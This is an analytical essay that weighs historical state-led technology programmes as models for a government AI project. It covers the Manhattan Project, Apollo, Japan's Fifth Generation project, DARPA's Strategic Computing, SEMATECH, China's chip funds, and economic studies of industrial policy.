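To make sure the parts fit together, NASA kept enough engineers of its own to set specifications and check the contractors' work, and hired General Electric to help. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, two other contractors, Boeing and Chrysler, wanted no "unannounced visits" from General Electric's engineers and could not see what use the engineers would be. Poor checking could be fatal. In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test,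 and investigators found fault with both NASA and the manufacturer. NASA and its contractors spent 21 months investigating, redesigning and testing before any Apollo crew flew.

Unlike Groves, NASA had to ask for its money in public. American Spacecraft's *Searching for Order* describes officials spending six months of every year justifying their needs to the White House budget office and Congress. James Webb, who ran the agency, was good at this and got on well with President Johnson. But according to NASA's history of its engineers, the budget began to decline in the 1966 fiscal year, three years before the landing. Apollo survived because most of the expensive development was already under way or finished.

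### What the two programmes cost

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* uses official histories to compare the costs. The table adds workforce figures from the two programmes' own records.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 1942–46 | Fiscal 1960–73 |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
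| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak year's spending | $939 million (1944) | $3.0 billion (1966) |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 (June 1944) | About 410,000, for all of NASA (1965) |

Other sources give different figures, usually because they count different things. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion because it stops at the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service dates the project's peak to 1946, which looks like a mistake, since the monthly figures in the Atomic Energy Commission's official history add up to $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. The 1944 figure was about 0.4% of that year's GDP, so the Service's figure for peak spending as a share of GDP is right.

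Estimates of Apollo's cost depend mainly on whether they include the rest of NASA. Berg and Ho use 0.8% of GDP, which covers the whole agency, while Apollo alone accounts for 0.4%. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts all of NASA at 5.3% of the federal budget in 1965, probably using an older definition of the budget that left out trust funds such as Social Security.

Headcounts at any one time understate how many people worked on the Manhattan Project, because turnover was high. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) estimates that it employed around half a million people in total by the end of the war. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had only a couple of thousand of the project's workers and accounted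 for 4% of its spending, while the fuel plants accounted for about 80%. Frontier AI also combines a small research staff with very expensive facilities, so an AI project would also be largely a construction project.

In both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government chose the goal, funded the work and coordinated it, while companies supplied most of the labour and much of the engineering. Neither programme therefore shows that civil servants can outperform private industry. If they are a precedent for AI, they are a better one for a state that directs companies than for a state laboratory that competes with them.

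### Why these programmes worked

The Congressional Research Service's third case helps show which features of the Manhattan Project and Apollo mattered, which is hard to tell from two successes alone. After the oil crisis of 1973, the federal government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo, with results that most people consider weaker. Peak spending on energy was a much smaller share of the economy. The energy programme also had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and companies and households had to want to buy the technology.

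Together the three histories suggest five conditions for success: a target that people can recognise when they reach it, science that is well enough understood at the start, one customer, no private market, and lasting political support. These conditions are not enough. The Soviet Moon landing programme had a clear target, familiar science, a state customer and no private market, but it failed, largely because it started late, had too little money and split the work between rival design bureaus. No one had the authority over the whole programme that Groves and NASA had over theirs.

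Frontier AI's biggest weakness as a candidate for this kind of project is that it lacks a clear target. Anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come back from the Moon. Artificial general intelligence, the usual goal of proposals for an AI Manhattan Project, has no agreed test, so a government could declare victory early or keep spending indefinitely. "Matching the frontier" is easier to measure, but the frontier moves, as South Korea found with its own target. A narrower goal would suit a state-led project much better. For example, the government could ask for a system that finds the serious flaws in the software running the power grid, and have expert hackers check what it missed.

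The science is closer to ready. In the Manhattan Project, "known science" meant a theory good enough to act on. Groves told DuPont to start designing the plutonium plant on 1 December 1942, a day before the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. AI developers likewise know that more compute and better data have repeatedly produced better models. But while the physicists could calculate how much fuel a bomb needed, nobody can say in advance how much compute will produce a particular ability. Much of the practical knowledge in AI is also a trade secret, whereas Groves's scientists could start from decades of published physics. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the bomb are about talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying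 them.

Whether an AI model has one customer depends on its purpose. A model for breaking foreign codes would have one, and the intelligence agencies could specify exactly what they wanted, while a general-purpose model has many. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that the two programmes' success "did not depend on the widespread adoption by individuals and firms". NASA could dictate the design of a Moon rocket because it was the only buyer, but the Pentagon could not do the same with Claude, partly because it was a small customer for a product that sold well elsewhere.

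The biggest difference from 1942 is that AI has a private market. DuPont could accept a one-dollar fee because nobody else was paying for plutonium, but an AI lab that worked only for the government would give up most of its business. Its researchers own shares that would lose value, and they could leave, as some DeepSeek researchers did. The bomb needed public money because no investor would have paid for it, whereas the market already supplies much of the money for AI. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, a little more than private investors put into American AI in 2024.

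Political support for a state-led AI project would have to last longer than it did for Apollo. NASA could finish after its budget had started to fall because its goal was fixed. If an AI project lost its funding at the same stage, private labs could overtake it within a year. Secrecy protected the Manhattan Project from losing political support, but a government could hardly hide a project that bought a large part of the world's AI chips. South Korea's government began reconsidering its AI contest after only 14 months.

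Frontier AI therefore meets only the condition about science reasonably well, out of the five. A project for a specific government purpose, such as codebreaking or protecting the power grid, could meet most of them. A race to general intelligence, the project people propose most often, least resembles the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Gibbons criticises the wider habit of treating AI like nuclear weapons, and one of her examples is command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of an AI company can also make a momentous decision almost alone, by releasing a model, but the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a model to the public. She finds the analogy useful in one respect, because it highlights the danger of giving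 one person so much responsibility. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

A crash programme seems poorly suited to gaining time. Groves told his scientists to move from the laboratory to production in record time, with less caution than usual. The Manhattan Project was also hard to stop. By late 1944 Allied investigators had established that Germany was far from building a bomb, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project on grounds of conscience.

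The historian Adam Tooze objects to the analogy for a different reason. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that it is comforting because people remember the Manhattan Project as a race that the right side won. A Chinese version of his newspaper column, Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划* (2026), stresses that today's threat came from the private sector, out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argues that the government owned the bomb project but is only a "tenant" in the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that the White House likens to the Manhattan Project.

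Defenders of the analogy can accept most of this and still argue that AI calls for the same kind of response as the bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within years and that authoritarian states are racing to build it. He argues that only a government can provide a proper chain of command, manage the safety problems and stop the technology from spreading. Like Gibbons, he worries about powerful executives, and he writes that "random CEOs" should not have "the nuclear button".

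How urgent a state-led AI project is depends partly on whether there is a race. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the United States and China are not in one, and that it would not be worth running anyway. The wartime record is a reason to be cautious about claims of a race, because the American government spent years racing a German programme that barely existed. But it could not have known that in 1942, and waiting for proof would have been reckless if Germany had been ahead. Wellerstein dislikes the Manhattan Project analogy, but accepts that a new project of that kind could be justified by a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb seemed then. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI is such a threat, which the history of the 1940s cannot settle.

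The security argument for a state-led project is weaker than it sounds. A government can vet staff, isolate computers and use its intelligence services to look for spies, and AI companies probably do need that kind of help. But the Manhattan Project had all the powers of a state at war, and Soviet spies still stole its main secrets. A stolen AI model might also be more useful than stolen bomb designs were, because a thief with enough chips could run it immediately, whereas using the bomb designs required plants like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge to produce plutonium or enriched uranium.

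The defence is strongest on concentrating resources. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes calls to bring public and private talent together around AI infrastructure, as the original project did for the atomic effort. American labs now divide the available chips and researchers between them and repeat much of one another's work. Berg and Ho estimate that simply putting the country's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. Groves had a similar advantage because every promising route to a bomb was under his command, so he could use one plant's output as another's input.

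Groves built his plants mostly from nothing, though, on former farmland. The chips for an AI project are already in data centres that serve paying customers, and the people who know how to use them already have employers. To pool both quickly, the government would have to take over part of an existing industry, with or without the owners' agreement.

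## State computing programmes in Japan, the United States and China

Governments have also run large computing programmes, including two in the 1980s that aimed to build intelligent machines. These programmes are closer precedents for AI than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing, because computing already had strong companies, paying customers and products that went out of date within a few years.

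### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. It called them the fifth generation because engineers grouped earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense chips. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Japan's electronics companies lent engineers to a new institute, ICOT, and the government paid for almost all the work.

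ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of the steps a computer should follow, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given a list of parents and a rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, for example, it can find every grandmother. ICOT's researchers thought that AI would consist largely of such reasoning, and that a computer could do it much faster by trying many rules at once. So they designed processors for logical inference and linked hundreds of them. They aimed for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, at a time when ordinary computers managed at most about 100,000.

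By 1992 ICOT had built the machines, and their peak speed reached the lower end of that range. But ordinary chips had caught up. Intel and other chipmakers sold general-purpose processors in huge numbers and spent the profits on faster ones, while ICOT's partners built a few special processors for a single customer. Researchers elsewhere also wrote better compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions for a chip, so logic programs ran fast on standard workstations. Few buyers wanted an expensive machine that was good at only one thing. After the project ended, its researchers adapted their main language to ordinary computers.

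The logic-based approach required people to write rules by hand, and the programs failed in situations that nobody had foreseen. Faster chips could not solve this deeper problem. AI later advanced mainly by learning from large amounts of data. ICOT was right that AI would need many processors working at once, but today those processors mostly do arithmetic rather than logic.

In June 1992 the *New York Times* ran the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". According to a summary by Watkins, the article did credit the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Researchers who had dealt with ICOT judged the project more favourably. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised it for showing that logic could be an efficient common framework for designing machines and software. Treleaven, in *Report on the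 Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the plan was the most valuable part. To write it, Japan had brought together its leading experts, collected the best information from abroad, built a consensus and passed the result on to industry. This is a good way to inform an industry, but the consensus was wrong about the future of AI and committed the whole project to one approach.

### Strategic Computing

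Worry in Washington about the Fifth Generation project helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win money for its own programme. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the programme, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". War on the Rocks puts the spending at over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA paid universities and companies, rather than a central institute like ICOT, to work on faster chips, parallel computers, computer vision, speech recognition and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human experts.

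The plan tied this research to three military applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists them as a driverless vehicle for the Army, a system to help the Navy manage battles, and an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots called the "pilot's associate". Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement inside DARPA about whether to promise these applications. Robert Kahn, who led its computing research, felt that the technology was too uncertain to name its uses in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also knew it was uncertain, but thought the agency had to promise applications to get a bigger budget. Cooper got the money, though Kahn's doubts about the applications turned out to be mostly right.

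The Army's vehicle drove about a kilometre of road in 1985, at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. Within two years it could reach 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changes in the light still caused errors in its vision system, and DARPA gave up on the vehicle before the end of the decade. The pilot's associate worked in simulators but never became standard equipment in fighter cockpits. The Navy's expert system, which helped the Pacific Fleet keep track of which ships were ready for duty, was the most practical result.

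The programme's tools lasted longer. DARPA paid to expand MOSIS, a service that put many researchers' chip designs on one wafer so that a university group could get a working chip cheaply. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote Mach, the core of an operating system for computers with several processors, and Apple later built macOS partly on it. In 1988 another Carnegie Mellon group produced Sphinx, which could recognise continuous speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. Sphinx relied on statistical patterns in recordings, an approach much closer to modern AI than the hand-written rules in most of the programme's expert systems.

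Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), calls the results mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. The driverless vehicle supports this view. In 2005 several cars finished a DARPA race across the Mojave Desert without drivers, building on two more decades of research and much better computers. A twenty-year wait is acceptable for a research agency but would be too long for a government trying to overtake today's AI labs.

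### Two chip programmes that seemed to work

Japan had an earlier success, which partly explains why Washington took the Fifth Generation project so seriously. In 1976 MITI launched a project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs a great many components onto one chip, to keep up with IBM. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* names the five participating companies as Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The companies and the government spent about 70 billion yen in four years. Subsidies covered 29 billion, so the companies paid nearly 60%.

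The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes a joint laboratory staffed by researchers from the companies and a state laboratory. They focused on problems all five companies shared, such as drawing finer circuits and growing better silicon crystals, while each company designed its own chips. Japanese firms soon dominated the market for a new generation of memory chips, and in 1986 Japan overtook the United States in total chip sales.

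Critics dispute how much of this was MITI's doing. Even *VLSI Revisited*, which treats the project as a success, includes a "contrarian view". Sceptics argue that the joint laboratory accounted for only a small part of the spending, that the companies shared little of their own laboratories' work, and that fear of IBM would have made them invest anyway. Japan's state telephone company was also running its own chip programme. The trade dispute that followed may have improved the project's reputation, because American chipmakers wanted to show that they faced an unfair, state-run competitor, and MITI was happy to take the credit.

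Fourteen of the largest US chipmakers responded by forming a consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987. Together they paid $100 million a year, which the federal government matched. The National Academies put the government's total contribution at about $850 million and note that the companies agreed to send good people to the consortium. The members were at first supposed to work together on ways of making chips, but they were reluctant to share their secrets with competitors. SEMATECH therefore shifted its focus to the suppliers of chipmaking equipment, which all the members needed.

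American chipmakers regained first place in world sales in 1993. The next year, SEMATECH's board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996. The consortium continued on its members' fees, which is fairly good evidence that the members found it useful.

It is less clear whether SEMATECH was worth the public money spent on it. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) said that its record confirmed "all the darkest suspicions of industrial-policy critics". According to a later Reason article, *No Thanks For Sharing*, one cause of resentment was that members could buy SEMATECH-funded equipment six to nine months before other firms, so taxpayers were helping large firms get ahead of small ones. Three of the 14 members had left by then. SEMATECH also failed to save GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuits, which closed in 1993 despite years of support. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and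 Klenow, 1996) found that members cut their own research spending, which suggests that SEMATECH saved them from duplicating work but weakens the case for subsidising the consortium. The American recovery also had causes largely unrelated to SEMATECH, including Intel's success with microprocessors and South Korean competition for Japan's memory makers.

### China's chip funds

China's government has invested far more in chips than Japan or the United States did in these programmes. It invests mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies and has raised money three times. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026) gives the sums, and TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes the investments.

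| Fund | Started | Capital (billion yuan) | Main investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.72 | Chip factories, especially those of SMIC and Hua Hong; the memory maker YMTC |
| Second | 2019 | 204.15 | SMIC again; the memory maker CXMT; more of the supply chain |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | Chipmaking equipment and materials, advanced packaging, AI chips |

The total of 687 billion yuan is roughly $100 billion. Anthropic would spend that much on compute in two and a half years at its recent rate. Fortune (2024) described the third fund, which later financed the national AI fund, as about the same size as the American CHIPS Act.

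Officials and executives stole some of the money. In July 2022 investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that manages its assets. The Communist Party later expelled Lu for bribery and embezzlement. Cao reports in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* that Lu had also bought and decorated company properties for "personal enjoyment". Both men were still awaiting trial in spring 2026.

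The most spectacular case was Zhao Weiguo, who built Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed company, into a chip conglomerate by buying other firms. In May 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence (Caixin, *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption*, 2025). Xiao's *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* reports that the court found Zhao had illegally obtained over 470 million yuan in state assets and caused the state more than 890 million yuan in losses. These sums are small next to the more than 200 billion yuan Unigroup owed when it defaulted on a bond in November 2020. Even if the court found only a fraction of the corruption, reckless borrowing was probably a much larger problem than theft. But even Unigroup's record is mixed, because it founded YMTC, now one of China's most successful chip companies.

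By late 2026 the results differed a good deal between the three kinds of chip that matter for AI.

**Logic chips.** SMIC is China's most advanced manufacturer of logic chips, which do the calculations. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes it as the country's only foundry (a factory that makes other companies' chips) with "7-nanometre-class" technology, and reports that it was running at 93.7% of capacity. TSMC reached that level of technology in 2018 and has since moved to 2 nanometres. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an examination of a recent phone chip found that SMIC had packed the components more densely, but that the chip was still much less efficient than foreign ones. SMIC lags partly because China can't buy the Dutch machines that TSMC uses to print its finest circuits. SMIC also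 can't meet demand for the chips it is able to make. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for its limited capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

The Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT looks like the biggest success. Park (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, reports that its share of world sales of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter. Its revenue grew by 613%, but this exaggerates its progress. A shortage had driven up prices and the whole market grew by 369%, so CXMT's revenue would have more than quadrupled even if its share had not changed.

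China is far behind in making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM chips that AI chips need. No Chinese company makes it in volume yet, although Huawei ships some from a source it does not name (Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). CXMT reportedly plans to start making HBM3E, a recent version, even though only 20% to 30% of its output has been usable so far (Hess (2026), *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

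**AI accelerators** are the specialised chips that train and run models. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for them fell to 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). This is partly due to Huawei's progress and partly due to American export controls, since Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44%. Not every AI chip sold can train a leading model, a distinction Li (2026) makes in the title of *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites an estimate that China supplies only 6% of the world market for AI chips but accounts for 20% to 30% of demand. Huawei has brought its next processor forward by nine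 months to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026).

It is hard to say how much the Big Fund contributed, though it certainly supplied a significant amount of money. In June 2026 it became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, after a deal that Cao (2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*) connects to SMIC's shortage of capacity. Luo, Song and Xie (*National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*) found that the fund's investments raised chip companies' value, partly by easing their access to finance. But higher valuations don't show that the companies' chips improved, and American controls also helped by leaving Chinese companies little choice but to buy from SMIC and Huawei. The first two funds have now begun to sell some of their shares. If the companies keep growing without more state money, the case for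 the funds will be stronger.

### What separated the better results from the worse

These five programmes offer some evidence on whether governments succeed by setting precise targets, a question Allan and Nahm left open.

| Programme | Technical path | Main output | Companies' own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project | Mostly known | Shared tools and methods | More than half |
| SEMATECH | Mostly known | Shared equipment | About half |
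| China's chip funds | Mostly known | Factories, later tools | Varies; much of it state credit |
| Fifth Generation | Unknown | One family of machines | Very little |
| Strategic Computing | Unknown | Three applications, many tools | Very little |

The two consortia differ from the Fifth Generation project on all three points, so comparing them with it cannot show which difference mattered. Comparisons within one country or programme are more useful.

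Japan's later history suggests that catching up is easier than leading. When its chip industry slumped in the 1990s, the government launched what *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) calls "an armada of projects" modelled on the VLSI project, but they did not restore Japan's dominance. The method and many of the companies were the same, but in 1976 Japan could follow IBM, and by the 1990s it had to choose its own direction. A strong yen and new Korean rivals also hurt the industry, so the comparison is not conclusive. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a reason to expect this pattern. A single vision for an industry can save resources, but it "may be ill advised in the earliest stages of development", when nobody knows which approach will win.

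Strategic Computing is the clearest example of the value of shared tools, because its tools and applications had the same sponsor and date from the same period. A tool can succeed if anyone finds a use for it, even one its sponsor never considered, whereas the Army's vehicle had to do one particular thing by a deadline.

The evidence that company funding helps is weaker. Companies that pay half the bill have a reason to send their best people and to leave if they get nothing back, as three SEMATECH members did. MITI had no such departures to warn it that ICOT's work wasn't useful, and few people wanted ICOT's software when MITI offered it for free in 1992. But companies also waste money, especially when they can borrow it easily, as Unigroup did.

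A country that leads in AI only partly knows how to make further progress. Its labs can expect more compute to produce better models, which helps them plan much as the chip industry's roadmap helped chipmakers. But they have also needed new ideas, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, and nobody knows which idea will matter next. Several competing labs can try different ones. A single American project could do so too, as the Manhattan Project did with its fuels, but its leaders would be under pressure to choose one idea and build around it. ICOT's special processors show the risk of designing expensive hardware for a method that may soon fall out of favour.

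A national frontier model is also a single product, even if it has many uses, and publishing its weights would not guarantee that anyone wanted it. The American government could do more good with shared tools, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities or stronger protection against theft. The leading labs are already risking a great deal of their own and their investors' money. If the government paid for everything, it would lose the signal that those investors and the labs' customers now provide.

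A follower country is better placed. It can read published research, download Chinese open-weight models and hire people who have trained similar ones, so it knows roughly what to build. Its companies have less money, so a subsidy is more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen. It would still do best to spend the subsidy on things several developers can share, as South Korea's contest partly did with public datasets and borrowed GPUs. South Korea also follows the consortia in planning to make companies match the state's investment in its new frontier project, whereas the Saudi state's investment fund owns Humain.

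Followers can sometimes overtake the leader, as Japan did in memory chips within a few years of the VLSI project. But Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC were already large and capable chipmakers in 1976, and they could buy most of the foreign equipment they needed. SMIC is also large and capable, but it cannot buy most of the foreign equipment it needs. Most countries that want a frontier model have no comparable chipmaker and cannot buy most of the equipment either.

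## What economists have measured about state-directed technology

Case histories can't show how far China's chipmakers would have got without the Big Fund, or whether American chipmakers would have recovered without SEMATECH. Economists try to estimate such effects by comparing firms, industries or places that received state support with similar ones that did not. But governments do not hand out support at random, which creates what economists call the selection problem. A comparison will overstate a subsidy's effect if officials backed firms that were going to succeed anyway, and it can make a useful subsidy look harmful if they rescued firms in trouble.

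Many older studies did little to solve this problem. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) describe the earlier research as largely correlational. It reported whether supported industries did better or worse than others without establishing why. They think the newer work is much more rigorous and, on the whole, more favourable to industrial policy. But the newer methods only work for policies with a usable comparison group and good records, and such policies may not be typical.

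### Police contracts and facial recognition

One of the best-designed studies looks at the AI industry itself. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman examined whether police contracts helped Chinese facial-recognition firms develop products for private customers. Police forces hire these firms to analyse video from street cameras. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm can train its algorithms on such data and then use them in commercial products, such as software that follows shoppers around a store.

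Simply comparing firms that had contracts with firms that did not would be misleading. The police may hire the better firms, and a contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data. So the researchers narrowed the comparison in steps:

1. They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. They found 1,095 firms with at least one contract.
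2. They counted each firm's new software in official registration records, and trained a neural network to sort the products into commercial, government and general ones.
3. They compared each firm's output before and after its first police contract. This removes lasting differences between firms, such as a more talented founder. Comparing firms over the same period also removes the growth of the industry as a whole.
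4. They divided the contracts by how much data probably came with them. A contract was "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Firms in both groups had won police contracts, so both had gained the money and the connections.

As an invented example, suppose that over three years a typical firm without a contract adds one commercial product, a firm with a data-scarce contract adds three, and a firm with a data-rich contract adds five. Winning a data-scarce contract then adds two products, and the richer data adds another two. The actual estimate of the data's effect was also about two products over three years.

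The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can prove that, but their output followed similar paths before the contracts, which makes it more plausible. Beraja and colleagues also checked whether the data-rich contracts involved different tasks, or gave firms better access to capital or local customers, and concluded that these differences did not explain the result. The firms also developed more government software, so their commercial work had not come at the expense of software for the police.

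The study's main weakness is its measurements. The number of cameras is only a proxy for how much data each firm received, which nobody observed. The neural network assigned products to the right kind of customer about 72% of the time. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality. The study also does not compare the firms' gains with the harm to the people under surveillance.

### Wartime research and the space race

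In the Second World War the American government paid for research on an unprecedented scale through a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), run by Vannevar Bush. For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin, rockets and early computing. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

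Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They measured the share of each cluster's patents that OSRD had funded in the 1940s, and followed patenting from 1930 to 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD money, relative to their pre-war levels. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where OSRD had put its main radar laboratory, patents in computing and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell afterwards, but by 1965 they were again more than ten times the 1935 figure. Most of this later growth came from firms and inventors that had not worked for OSRD, including firms that moved in or started up nearby.

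OSRD selected the researchers who could deliver good results fastest, but it chose projects for their use in the war and gave little thought to later commercial demand. Patenting in the more and less heavily funded clusters had also followed the same trend until 1940. A harder problem is that the clusters compete with one another. If a radar engineer moves from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two grows even though the country has gained nothing. Gross and Sampat accept that they are measuring this gap rather than the national gain. They also find that American patenting in these fields rose relative to foreign patenting after the war, which suggests a national gain, although the war had done far more damage to Britain and France.

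The economic effects of the space race look less impressive. NASA hired firms that already had the most promising technology, so those firms might have grown anyway. To get around this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to identify what spaceflight required, and searched American patents from before 1958 for similar technical terms. They could then identify which industries in which counties had suitable skills before NASA existed, without relying on NASA's choices. They compared manufacturing in those places with manufacturing elsewhere from 1947 to 1992.

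In the American Economic Association interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by some 35 to 50%. Neighbouring counties and other local industries had no measurable gains, and the favoured firms became larger but not more productive. Whalley adds that a dollar of spending produced only about 30 cents of extra output. In Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft, that figure was $1.60, which suggests that it depends heavily on the method of calculation. They also found no productivity gain in the draft, so that conclusion is more secure.

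The study's main limitation is that it covers only manufacturing and NASA's contractors. It leaves out any benefits from the money NASA spent at universities and its own research centres, where the work may have been more basic.

Kantor explains the weak results by saying that Apollo "cobbled together ideas that were already existing". Many OSRD projects, however, opened up fields that had barely existed before the war. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also measure different things. The 2023 draft found that NASA's patents increased, more so after the race than during it, while productivity stayed flat. If Gross and Sampat had measured productivity in factories, OSRD might look less impressive too.

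Public research in general seems to be a good investment. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that warns against cutting such research, cites a May 2025 working paper in which Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate that US federal non-defence research brings social returns of 140 to 210%. Social returns include the benefits to everyone, not only to whoever did the research. The estimate is an average over many agencies and thousands of projects, so it is much better evidence for a broad research budget than for one enormous programme.

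### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

In 1973 South Korea's government began to promote six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It did so because it feared that American troops would leave and it had no arms industry. The main tool was cheap credit. Half of all domestic credit was subsidised "policy loans", at interest rates about five percentage points below ordinary ones. The government also gave the chosen industries tax breaks and let them import supplies duty-free.

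Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1972 to 1986. The targeted industries' output grew over 100% more than the others', and their output per worker was more than 15% higher. Industries that bought from the targeted ones also grew, while those that supplied them gained little. Some benefits, especially in exports, appeared fully only after the drive ended.

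Selection bias is less of a problem here than in most studies of industrial policy. Foreign lenders had refused to finance earlier projects of this kind, and the World Bank had concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel", so the government was not simply backing obvious winners. The companies did not obtain the policy by lobbying, and it ended because President Park was assassinated in 1979, not because the industries had succeeded or failed. Lane also compared the Korean industries with the same industries abroad to check whether heavy industry was growing quickly everywhere.

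The largest gap in Lane's study is that it leaves out the cost of the drive. It also doesn't estimate the effect on the economy as a whole, and an industry can double its output and still be a poor use of the money. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao estimated both for modern China in a 2025 working paper for the International Monetary Fund. They put the cost of China's industrial policy at about 4% of GDP a year, and estimated that the policy lowers national productivity by around 1.2% because capital and workers end up in the wrong firms. Their result depends on an economic model instead of a natural comparison group.

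South Korea could also follow the example of Japan, which had built the same industries a few years earlier. Korean planners borrowed parts of their programme directly from a Japanese plan. The study is therefore strong evidence about state-led efforts to catch up with other countries, but not about efforts to develop new technology first.

### The Chinese state as an investor

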